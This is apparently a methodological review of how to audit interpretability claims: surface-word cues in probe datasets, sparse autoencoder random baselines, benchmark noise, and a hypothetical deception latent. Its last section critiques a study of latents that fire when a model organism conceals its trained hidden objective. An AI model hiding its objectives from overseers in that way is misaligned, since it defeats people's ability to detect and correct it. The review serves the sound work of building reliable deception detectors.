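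They then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One says that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need to look up live inventory, but the answer is in the request. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B and for three classifiers that see only the text:

| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 94.02% | 60.45% |
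| Counts of words and two-word phrases | 83.26% | 38.64% |
| Words, phrases and short character sequences | 85.98% | 35.91% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.13% | 37.27% |

In the second column, the probe's accuracy falls by a third, so 94% overstated how well it detects these properties when the wording doesn't help. But its lead over word counts doubles, from about 11 points to 22, so the probe must be using information that word counts don't capture.

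Misleading requests may be harder even for a system that ignores the cues. Testing each request again without the misleading phrase would show how much of the fall came from the phrase. The probe's accuracy also varied widely across the three properties. It was right on 97.26% of requests that targeted changes to the outside world, 72.73% of those that targeted outside information, and 67.14% of those that targeted calculation. Choo and colleagues labelled the first property by the explicit verbs in a request, so "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing and "book a hotel" as changing something. This ties the property much more closely to wording than deception is.

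### Pairs written from one template

A corpus designer can prevent some cues by controlling how the generator writes each pair. In *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026), the generator imitates sentences from old books. It writes two versions with the same sentence structure, one with a concept such as ambition and one without it. In one pair, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers, and Sarah posts that she needs her followers to see something. The researchers keep a pair only if a separate classifier gives the two versions opposite labels. Sentence structure then can't predict the label, because each structure appears equally often with both labels.

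The texts now match in structure and approximate length but differ in vocabulary. A probe could learn to associate "aim" and "million" with ambition. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since a text can hardly express ambition without words associated with it.

In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) build vectors that push a model from one word towards another, such as from "treasury" to "bank", using short lists of clues for each word. Their first filter drops a pair of lists if a clue is one of the two words or a near-synonym, or if the lists differ in length by more than two tokens. After all four filters, about 130 of every 500 pairs remain.

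One of the later filters works against this aim. It drops material that a probe on the model's activations can't separate well enough, on the grounds that a vector built from it would be useless. That seems reasonable for steering, but any remaining giveaway in the wording makes material easier to separate and so more likely to pass the filter. A team that wants to test whether a feature represents a concept should avoid selecting its texts this way.

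### Feature Stories

The largest corpus of this kind is Feature Stories, which Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) released with *From Stories to Features*. It contains 2,072,000 stories covering 1,036 pairs of opposites related to AI safety, such as admitting and hiding an error, and cost about $500 to generate.

For each pair of opposites, a person supplies a description of one or two sentences. A language model then creates a situation with a protagonist and some fixed facts, and writes two stories from it, one for each side. It does this for ten situations in each combination of five languages and ten genres, which include diaries, news reports and fables. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each produce a full set, for a total of 1,000 stories per side.

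Scherbakov and colleagues then compute a difference-in-means vector for each pair at every layer of six models. The approach comes from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which used generated stories to find vectors for emotions. As Scherbakov and colleagues describe it, that study compared each emotion with the average of all the others, then removed components found in neutral text to control for what the stories shared besides emotion. They see two weaknesses in this method. Most of the other emotions are negative, so a vector for "calm" may mainly separate pleasant from unpleasant. The stories for different emotions were also unrelated, so a vector could pick up differences in topic and tone. They try to solve both problems by comparing each concept with a named opposite in the same situation.

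It removes most differences in topic but not differences in wording, as Scherbakov and colleagues' own audit shows. In the English stories about errors, "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 about admitting one and in none of the 200 about hiding one. By the formula above, that word alone gives an AUROC of about 0.60. In another pair, which contrasts secret messages with harmless obfuscation, the phrase "no hidden" appears in 33 of the harmless stories and in none of the others, apparently because the generator tends to state that nothing is being hidden.

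To measure the combined effect, they applied the difference-in-means method to words instead of activations. They represented each English story by its counts of words and two-word phrases, giving rarer ones more weight. The resulting vector separated held-out stories with a median AUROC of 0.986 across the 1,036 pairs. Removing 107 common function words, such as "the" and "to", lowered the median to 0.984. With shuffled labels, the median was at or just below 0.5.

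Vectors built from the activations on 128 stories per side scored between 0.985 and 0.997 on held-out stories, depending on the model. The word-count baseline does about as well in English, so these scores are not strong evidence on their own that the model represents these concepts. The small gap between the two results means little because the tests used different mixtures of languages.

Word counts scored only 0.834 for truthfulness and lying, the pair closest to latent 7,041. The two sides of this pair use more similar words than most, which leaves more room for a vector to do better than word counts and so give evidence that it captures something besides wording. But this pair also needs more stories than most before its vector settles on a stable direction, and it was among the slowest 5% in every model. In general, vectors settled more slowly when the two sides used similar vocabulary.

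A direction can have a high AUROC and still depend heavily on which stories were used to build it. With eight stories per side, the vectors had a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93, yet two vectors built from different stories for the same pair of opposites had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. Two research teams using the same method with different stories could easily report substantially different vectors as "the" direction for a concept.

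### New languages, genres and generators

Scherbakov and colleagues also tested each vector on new kinds of story by building it without one language, genre or generator and then scoring the stories they had left out. They compared its direction with that of a vector built only from the omitted stories.

| Left out | Median AUROC on the omitted stories | Cosine similarity of the two vectors |
|---|---|---|
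| One language | 0.997–0.999 | 0.947–0.959 |
| One genre | 0.999–1.000 | 0.914–0.920 |
| One generator | 0.993–0.998 | 0.865–0.873 |

The result for languages is the most useful. English word counts would be almost useless on Mandarin stories, so the vectors can't depend on the vocabulary of one language. They could still depend on what particular words mean, since a multilingual model probably represents "sorry" and its Mandarin equivalent in similar ways. Some vectors even promote words in languages that the corpus doesn't contain. In Qwen3-8B, the cooperation vector promotes Korean and Japanese words meaning "together" and "each other".

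Changing the generator affected the direction more than changing the language did. Chance explains little of this, because vectors from two random halves of the stories have a similarity of 0.994 or more. Part of each vector must therefore reflect the generator that wrote the stories, and not only its style, because each generator also invented its own situations. The high AUROC shows that the shared part is enough to separate the stories, but both generators received the same instructions and sample stories, so they may share cues. If both have people who admit errors say "sorry", for example, leaving one generator out won't expose that cue.

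### Masking the telltale words

A more direct approach is to remove the suspicious words. For each of ten pairs of opposites, Scherbakov and colleagues listed the 30 most distinctive words on each side, based on how many English stories contained them. They replaced every occurrence of these 60 words with a random neutral noun such as "thing", "place" or "item", then rebuilt the vectors from Qwen3-8B's activations. As a control, they replaced 60 other words.

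At the layer reported in detail, eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The similarity was 0.91 for universalism and only 0.78 for utilitarian arguments. It was between 0.98 and 1.00 for all the controls.

If two vectors have cosine similarity c, then 1 − c² is the fraction of one vector's squared length that lies outside the other's direction. This fraction is 4% to 12% for the eight most stable vectors and 39% for the utilitarian one. So for most of the tested concepts, the vector doesn't depend on a handful of obvious words. This rules out the simplest surface-cue explanation, in which a vector for admitting errors is just a vector for "sorry".

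Less obvious cues could remain, such as phrases, sentence length, tone and the hundreds of other words that differ slightly in frequency between the two sides. Running the word classifier again on the masked stories would show how much it can still learn from them. If it still scored 0.95, the stability of the vectors would be weak evidence.

The control replacement may also have changed far fewer tokens than replacing the telltale words did, because the control words only had to appear in five stories and many were probably rare. Each vector averages activations over whole stories, so changing fewer tokens would probably shift it less. A fairer control would replace words as common as the telltale ones. The ten pairs also don't include truthfulness and lying, and the results for universalism and utilitarian arguments show that one concept's stability can't be assumed for another.

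Scherbakov and colleagues also found that, near the first layer of Qwen3-8B, a token's score on a vector had a correlation of 0.36 with how strongly the token's own word was associated with one side. This correlation fell to 0.075 by the final layer. In the middle layers, the score depended more on the preceding words, with a correlation of 0.44 at one layer, and punctuation marks gave the clearest readings. A full stop has no meaning of its own, so its score must reflect the text before it. But the score could still reflect how many telltale words that text contains.

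### Leaving synthetic text behind

A search of ordinary text can rule out cues that exist only in generated stories. Scherbakov and colleagues took 128,000 real chatbot conversations and 128,000 passages from web pages. For each side of each pair of opposites, they kept the 128 texts from each collection that scored highest on the vector. In each text, they marked at most five short passages around the strongest readings and asked another language model whether any of these passages clearly expressed the concept.

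Every pair of opposites had at least one confirmed example in each of the three model families, and nearly all had at least 16. The vectors evidently respond to something that also occurs outside the stories, so the names or story formats a generator uses most often can't fully explain them.

This is a lenient test of whether the vectors detect the right concept. Only about half of the selected texts contained a confirmed passage, even though they were the highest-scoring of 128,000. The model that judged them was given the concept each passage was supposed to express, which may have biased it toward confirming matches. The vector for admitting errors often fired on apologies, which a keyword search would also find. Comparing the vectors with a search for each concept's 30 most distinctive words would show how much the activations add.

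Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with messages that differ only in one number. A user tells the model that they have taken some Tylenol (paracetamol) and feel great, and the researchers vary the dose. A feature that responds to danger should respond more strongly to 9,000 mg than to 1,000 mg, and vocabulary can't explain the difference because the rest of the message stays the same.

Scherbakov and colleagues repeated the test with Tylenol, ibuprofen and cough syrup. To check whether the vectors simply respond to larger numbers, they also used a message about how many steps a user had walked. The vectors they show moved steadily as the drug doses rose but hardly responded to the number of steps. However, they had used the same messages to pick these two vectors, which had the largest drug effects out of 1,036, and they compared them with only one random direction. This is the selection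 problem from the previous section. The result would be much more convincing if they had named a vector in advance or compared those two with the best of 1,036 random directions.

The deception team could adapt this idea by changing a fact instead of a dose. In one version of a dialogue, Mara looks into a box and sees it's empty. In the other, she sees a watch inside. Both times she tells the clerk, in the same words, that the box is empty. If latent 7,041 fires on her statement only in the second version, her choice of words can't be the reason.

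### When a cue goes unused

A cue in the data doesn't necessarily influence a model trained on it. In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, Xin (2026) tried to show this with GooseReason-0.7M, a set of 700,000 multiple-choice questions for training models to reason. Its makers hid part of a real document and asked a language model for plausible wrong replacements, so the correct option is always original text and the wrong ones are generated. A model could learn to pick whichever option looks least like generated text.

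Xin first tested whether five statistics, such as the rate of rare words and the variation in sentence length, could distinguish correct from incorrect options. A classifier using them had an AUROC of 0.562, close to guessing. It scored about 0.58 on mathematics and general science and 0.416 on programming. In the ten programming questions Xin inspected, every wrong option was the correct code with one small change, such as < in place of >. A score below 0.5 would be expected if such near-copies, which have opposite labels, were divided between the classifier's training and test sets.

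Xin then made a control corpus by having a language model paraphrase every option, correct or not, so that all the options were generated text. For programming questions, the rewriting changed only variable names, comments and layout, because a full paraphrase might have repaired the deliberate error. Two copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, were trained by reinforcement learning for 60 steps each, one on the original questions and one on the control corpus. The two training sets were the same size.

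Xin tested this with 900 new questions in paraphrased form, restoring one wrong option in each to its original wording. A model that relied on the style of the text should have tended to choose that option. Accuracy dropped by 0.021 for the model trained on the original data and by 0.027 for the control. Xin concludes that the cue was detectable but that the model didn't use it.

The experiment tests the right thing, but its results only weakly support that answer. With 900 questions, sampling error in each drop could be nearly two percentage points, so neither drop is clearly different from zero or from the other. Each corpus also had only one training run, and neither model had learned much. They scored 28.3% and 29.9% on the original questions, where guessing gives 25%, and both fell below 25% on the paraphrased ones. They may therefore not have learned the task's shortcuts yet.

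The test also has a problem. The wrong option that Xin restored was generated text, like all the original wrong options, so a model that had learned to prefer human writing would have no obvious reason to choose it. A better test would replace a wrong option with a human-written passage.

The other studies in this section are better evidence that visible cues can go partly unused. Four of Namjoo and colleagues' nine probes did not improve significantly when the cues were removed from their training data, and one of these was right on 63.4% of the misleading pairs even with the cues left in. Choo and colleagues' probes still did much better than word counts when the wording suggested the wrong label. Both studies needed new text that separated the cue from the label to show this.

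The same experiment is easy to run on latent 7,041 because nothing needs retraining. The team could make two versions of each of its 100 test dialogues, one in which the speaker says "honestly" and one without the word. If the latent responds only to the word, its activation will change between versions, and it will separate deceptive from honest dialogues within either version with an AUROC of about 0.5. If it detects deception independently of the word, its AUROC will stay near 0.93 in both. A small rise in activation when the word appears would not be strong evidence against the latent detecting deception, since repeating "honestly" does make a speaker sound a little less honest.

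## How much does a clean audit add to the credibility of a feature claim?

An audit makes a feature claim more credible by ruling out ways in which a false claim could have produced the same score. Suppose the team gives latent 7,041 a 10% chance of being a real deception latent before testing it, and expects a real one to score above 0.9 in 80% of tests. By Bayes' rule, a score above 0.9 changes that 10% to

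(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × q)

where q is the chance that a latent with nothing to do with deception would also score above 0.9. If the test and selection sets share templates and the lies contain telltale words, q might be 0.6, and the probability rises only to 13%. If the score stays high after the team removes the shared templates, q might be 0.3 and the probability 23%. Ruling out the telltale words as well might lower q to 0.1, which gives 47%. These figures are invented, but they show why a clean audit of one leak adds little while another is still open.

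Even with no leaks at all, q is above zero. Experiments with partly random SAEs give some idea of how far above.

### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested whether the usual scores can distinguish a trained SAE from one that has learned much less. They first built synthetic activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. To match the data, they gave each SAE 3,200 latents and set it to use 20 at a time. They then counted the true directions that had a closely matching latent, defined as one with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

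When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active for each input, recovered 99.9% of them. Three other types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, yet their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variation in the activations. In a more realistic version, the rarest features fired about once in 300,000 samples and the most common fired in 6%. All four types explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%.

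These percentages count rare and common features equally, and the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the common ones. By a rough calculation, the most common 7% to 9% of features account for 50% to 59% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. The percentages therefore understate how well the SAEs recover common concepts and overstate how well they recover rare ones. Deliberate deception is probably rare in ordinary web text.

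The researchers then trained SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three baselines. One had a frozen decoder, so each latent's direction stayed random while the encoder learned when the latent should fire. Another had a frozen encoder, so the pattern that triggers each latent stayed random. The third had a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. For BatchTopK, the scores were:

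| SAE | Variation explained | Probing accuracy, best single latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The editing test measures whether one fact, such as which country the model places Paris in, can be changed without changing others, such as the language people speak there. In the abstract's main comparison, baselines score 0.69 against 0.72 for trained SAEs on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The abstract also gives 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, which measures how well a language model can predict when a latent fires from a written description. The probing and editing figures come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across two models and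 three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training runs per condition, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

For the claim that latent 7,041 detects deception, the most relevant baseline is the SAE with a frozen encoder, because the encoder determines when the latent fires. The frozen-decoder SAE's 0.692 is not very surprising, since its encoder is fully trained. The frozen-encoder SAE scores 0.638, about 60% of the way from guessing (0.5) to the trained SAE's score, so much of a latent's above-chance score can come from picking the best of 73,728 random patterns.

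The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some other direction, since √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.02 to a given feature, so the decoder has a lot of room to learn. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to 0.31, the editing score fell to 0.681, so most of the result remains under a much stricter limit.

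*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded in an earlier abstract that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms", but its later version presents the findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. The later conclusion is better supported, because a test that gives similar scores to good and bad SAEs can't show that the good ones are bad.

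On some tasks, trained SAEs clearly beat random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE latents to match related items in formal mathematics, biomedicine and code. Its preregistered rule required the trained SAE to beat a random dictionary of the same width (131,072) on at least 12 of 16 tasks. The trained SAE won 16 of 17 comparisons. The random dictionary was an imperfect control because 11% of its latents never fired on a calibration sample. The method also used many latents together, so the results provide little evidence about whether any individual latent is labeled accurately.

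### Random language models

Researchers can also randomise the language model and train an ordinary SAE on it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A language model wrote a description of each latent, and a model then used the description to judge whether the latent fires on marked tokens in a text. In the largest Pythia model, the AUROC of these judgements was similar for trained and random weights. It fell close to 0.5 only in a control where every occurrence of a word received fresh random input. Trained weights had a clearer advantage in the smallest models.

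A random model still gives each word a consistent activation pattern, so an SAE can learn a latent for the word "nature". The description "fires on the word nature" is then correct and easy to check. Heap and colleagues could still separate trained models from random ones by measuring how widely a latent's activity is spread over different tokens. The spread grew towards the later layers in trained models but generally stayed low in random models.

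Some SAE researchers gave much the same explanation in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One pointed out that the random-model latents shown as examples each fired on a single token, which makes them the easiest kind to describe. Bricken and colleagues, also quoted in the thread, had tried random weights in 2023 and found many single-token latents, as well as others that fired on seemingly arbitrary pieces of code or LaTeX and had no sensible interpretation.

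This answer is a convincing defence of SAEs, and the token measure supports it. It also implies that a high interpretability score is not enough. It applies less well to SAEs with frozen parts, which take a real model's activations as input. Some of their latents fired on words for kindness or on expressions about future deadlines, so they are not single-token features. For latent 7,041, the team could at least check how many different words it fires on. If nearly all its activity falls on "honestly", a good interpretability score adds nothing to the case for deception.

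### Which SAE scores can be trusted?

SAEBench is the standard collection of tests for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checked six of its measures in three ways. He scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, to see how much the seed alone changed the score. He scored other SAEs repeatedly during training, when a good measure should generally rise. Finally, he scored 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, where he could compare each score with how well the SAE had recovered the true features.

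Two measures did not reliably give better SAEs higher scores. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a biased classifier, for example on data where every doctor is male, then removes the latents tied to the bias and measures how much the bias shrinks. An ideal SAE built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the test removed 500 latents, SCR's correlation with the recovery of true directions was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important to one category and checks whether only that category suffers. Its standard version was almost uncorrelated with the recovery of true directions (−0.03), and versions that removed 50 or more latents gave lower scores as training went on.

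The most reliable measure was a version of probing based on the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, with 113 datasets instead of the original five. Chanin also calculated how far apart two single-run scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise. The threshold is about 3.93 standard deviations of the repeated scores:

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
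| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Fact editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, removing 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, removing 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The random-baseline study used the five-dataset version of probing. The gap of 0.029 between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder would be too small to count as a difference in a single run. Averaging three runs makes smaller differences detectable, but the trained SAE's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.026. The study therefore did not detect a difference in probing, but this is not strong evidence that none exists. Repeating the comparison on the 113 datasets would clearly improve it.

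These thresholds cover only the noise in scoring one SAE, and retraining adds more. When Chanin trained four similar SAE designs with three seeds each, a different design scored best for every seed on several measures. Only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Probe scores also hit a ceiling. On single features in the synthetic data, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 when the probe could use 16 latents, even though the SAEs differed considerably in how well they had recovered the true directions.

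The thresholds apply to averages over a whole SAE, not to one latent. Latent 7,041's AUROC of 0.93, measured on 50 dialogues of each kind, has a standard error of about 0.027 by the usual approximation, so a rival latent with an AUROC of 0.90 would not be clearly worse.

A reliable score can still be worse than a simpler method's. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods improved results. Their procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes did not help when training data were scarce or unbalanced, and on eight datasets with shifted test text they often generalised worse than logistic regression on the activations. In one task, recognising the phrase "living room", the eight latents that best separated the training examples included one for materials in scientific experiments. If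 a plain probe detects deception better than latent 7,041 does, the latent may still be worth naming, but its score is no reason to prefer it as a detector.

### The same feature on different text

A latent's name and score also depend on the corpus from which the describing model takes its examples. In van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the same latents received scores on the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code. The study measured reliability as

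ICC = variation between latents / (variation between latents + variation within latents)

An ICC of 1 means that each latent has the same score on every corpus, and an ICC near 0 means that a latent's score on one corpus barely predicts its score on another. Across four scoring methods and two language models, the ICC was between 0.02 and 0.41. The researchers count anything below 0.5 as poor.

The averages hid this instability. For Pythia-160M, the average score on one method stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora, while individual latents' scores rose and fell. The rankings were also unstable. On another method, the top-ten lists from the Pile and C4 shared fewer latents than the average of 0.4 expected from two random lists of ten drawn from a pool of 250.

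The wording of the explanations changed much less than the scores, remaining similar by two automatic measures even when the scores disagreed. Those measures may overstate the similarity, since short descriptions of text patterns tend to resemble one another. A team that generated similar descriptions of latent 7,041 from two different corpora could wrongly conclude that the latent's score would also be similar across corpora.

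Some change in scores between corpora is legitimate, because a latent for program code should score badly on Wikipedia. But that can't explain the disagreement between the Pile and C4, which are both largely general web text. Sampling noise probably explains much of it. Each corpus sample had only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, and drawing new examples from the same corpus also gave poor reliability, with ICCs from below zero to 0.35. Larger samples might give more reliable scores. Van der Ben and colleagues advise repeating the scoring on several random draws and reporting how much each latent's score changes.

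The SAE also depends on its training corpus. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived conditions that the features of an optimal sparse dictionary must meet. For example, no feature should fire only when another feature is firing. Real SAEs met these conditions on their training data but failed them more often on datasets further from that data. A public SAE trained on web pages may therefore divide up invented dialogues in odd ways.

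### Training the SAE again

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that two ordinary training runs on the same data can produce different concepts. A second SAE trained on the same activations might therefore lack a latent similar to latent 7,041, even if latent 7,041 corresponds to something in the model. Chanin cites a study in which runs with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. Delisle and Tan found more agreement, but studies define a match differently.

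Sparse autoencoders with similar reconstruction don't necessarily learn similar latents. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compared the similarity of decoder directions across seeds with the similarity between random dictionaries. In experiments with limited computation, training could look finished when judged by reconstruction while the similarity between runs was still within 1.5% of the random level.

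Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs trained on more data shared more latents with a reference SAE. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of activations with a reference trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder both matched the same reference latent with a cosine similarity above 0.7. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents were shared at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction and single-latent probing performance was already close to the reference's at much smaller budgets.

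Looser matches can be misleading. In one example from Ghosh and colleagues, a latent in the smaller SAE had an average alignment between 0.4 and 0.6 with its match in the reference SAE. The automatic description of the first latent was about medical topics such as cancer, while that of its match was about mathematical expressions and code. A pair with an alignment above 0.8 had nearly the same description, which was about comparative words such as those before "than".

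The figures may even overstate how well latents would match after retraining from scratch. In two of the three published example pairs, the matched latents have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random values. Retraining with a new seed would remove the advantage of that shared starting point.

If latent 7,041 fails to reappear in another SAE run, that would be evidence against treating it as a natural unit of the model, but much weaker evidence against the claim that the model represents deception somewhere. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which unstable latents clustered in small sets of directions that did recur from run to run. The model's information may therefore be stable even when SAEs divide it up differently.

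### What interventions add

The tests so far measure what a latent detects. Testing whether the model uses that latent requires an intervention, and interventions also need a random baseline, since changing almost any latent may have some effect.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* shows how much the results of the two kinds of test can differ, in a model that forecasts implied volatility (the size of future price swings suggested by option prices). Five families of concepts appeared consistently across seeds. Probes on the SAE's latents could also predict four properties of the market, explaining 27% to 49% of the variation in held-out data. But when the researchers changed individual latents, only the family for how far an option's agreed price lies from the current market price had more effect than matched random latents, at 4.49 times the baseline. The method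 would transfer easily to language models.

In the random-baseline study, the frozen decoder fell most clearly short of the trained SAE on interventions. The editing score averages whether the targeted fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore close to failure, while the trained SAE's 0.720 is a real success. The soft-frozen decoder did as well as the trained SAE, but it had some freedom to learn. At the other two layers tested, even the trained SAEs scored only between 0.51 and 0.53. The small gaps there are weak evidence about random features, because hardly any edits succeeded.

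### Matching results to claims

An audit result can support one grade of claim and leave another untouched. For latent 7,041, the main cases are:

| Result | "Detects deception" | "Represents deception" | "The model uses it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score on new templates, with a latent chosen beforehand | Supported for dialogues of this kind | Weak support | No evidence |
| Word counts score equally well | Still true of these dialogues | Untested | No evidence |
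| Latent fails on matched pairs with identical wording | Limited to texts with the usual wording | Defeated for this latent | No evidence about deception |
| Best latent in a random dictionary scores equally well | Still true, but unremarkable | Loses most of its support | No evidence |
| Retrained SAEs contain no similar latent | Unaffected for this SAE | Weakened for this latent | Unaffected |
| Changing the latent alters behaviour as predicted, more than random latents do | Not required | Strengthened | Supported |
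| Changing the latent has no more effect than changing random latents | Unaffected | Defeated on Harding's view | Weakened, though other latents may compensate |

A claim that a latent detects something is hard to refute because it covers only a stated kind of text. For example, a latent that measures answer length does detect hallucinations in HaluEval QA, where the false answers are much longer. The error is to claim that it detects hallucinations without limiting the claim to that dataset.

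Many leaks leave a claim untested without refuting it. If the team discovers that it chose latent 7,041 using the test dialogues, the score of 0.93 is no longer good evidence, but the latent might still detect deception. Refuting the claim requires a second test with no leak and enough data. Suppose the latent scores 0.55 on 50 new deceptive dialogues and 50 new honest ones. The margin of error is about 0.11 either way, so the result rules out a good detector. With ten of each, the margin would be about 0.26, and a true AUROC of 0.8 would still be possible.

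Some audits can both find a leak and test whether it fully explains a result, because we can work out what the audit should show if it does. Holding out each verb did this for the probes on sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave". A hash match between two files shows only that shared text could have helped.

### Forty-three concealment latents

A study posted on an online forum is a good test of these distinctions. It used the public replication of the auditing-game organism, built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and a public SAE with 65,536 latents. The data were 3,573 prompts, each with one reply that conceals the model's hidden objective and one that confesses it. The study averaged the layer-50 activations over each reply, passed the average through the SAE, and tested whether each latent differed between the two kinds of reply. It reports 43 latents that were significantly more active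 on the concealing replies.

The study corrected for the number of latents by requiring a p-value below 0.05/65,536, or about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. If none of the latents differed, the chance of even one passing would be only about 5%, so luck is a poor explanation for the 43 that did. However, one of the five example latents listed as significant has a p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the threshold.

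A tiny p-value also doesn't make a latent a good detector. The study gives no AUROC, but its p-values allow a rough estimate if the activations are approximately bell-shaped. With 3,573 replies on each side, an AUROC of about 0.53 is enough to pass the significance test. The most significant latent in the list, number 6725, would have an AUROC of about 0.58. Several latents together might do better, but no single listed latent resembles the hypothetical latent 7,041.

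The study reports that the signal appeared again in independent releases of the dataset. It doesn't report how many prompts or replies the releases share, or whether the same model wrote the text in each. Without an overlap audit, the second result may partly repeat the first.

The signal vanished when the study averaged over whole conversations instead of replies. Dilution is a simpler explanation for this than the author's, which is that the signal is confined to the reply. Both replies in a pair follow the same prompt, so if the reply makes up a fifth of the tokens, averaging over the whole conversation shrinks any difference in activation to a fifth of its size. Prompts also vary from pair to pair, which adds noise. A paired test would remove much of that noise, but the published code treats the two groups as unrelated, even though the description mentions paired tests. The disappearance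 therefore doesn't refute the original result or show much about where the signal is.

A comparison with the original Llama model, before its training as an organism, is more informative. These are the differences in average activation between concealing and confessing replies:

| Latent | Organism | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.0168 | About 0 |
| 6725 | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| 53054 | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
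| 57634 (consistent, but not significant after correction) | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

Latent 57634 separates the replies at least as well in a model that was never trained to hide this objective, so it probably responds to something in the text. The descriptions of two other latents suggest the same. Latent 6725 often fires on stock phrases in which a chatbot describes itself as an AI language model, and latent 53054 tends to fire on replies that begin by praising the question. A classifier based on word counts would find surface cues like these, but the study did not run one or compare reply lengths.

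The code also gives the model only the text of each reply, without the prompt, so the model processes a concealing answer rather than deciding to conceal anything. A latent that fires in this setting could help flag evasive text, but the experiment can't show that the latent tracks the model's intention.

Contamination is another open problem. The names of the dataset and the model files suggest that the organism was fine-tuned on these same pairs to prefer the concealing reply in each. If so, every concealing reply in the test is also one that training reinforced, and latent 33404, which shows no difference in the original model, could be responding to the reinforcement instead of the concealment. One control counts against the simplest version of this explanation, because the concealment latents showed no difference on a separate set of 57,000 pairs about exploiting reward-model errors.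 If the organism was trained on those pairs too, a latent that responds to any reinforced reply should have shown a difference there.

The study also used the same replies to find and measure the latents, with no held-out set, and did not compare them against a random dictionary. These omissions do not refute its result, but they leave it as a difference in averages on one dataset, a weaker finding than "detects" implies. The author makes no causal claim. New pairs written after the organism's release would address both contamination and the missing test set. To test latent 6725, the team writing those pairs could delete the stock phrases about being an AI language model from half of the concealing replies. If the latent stopped activating on that half, it would not represent concealment, though it might still be a fair detector of how this model usually conceals things.
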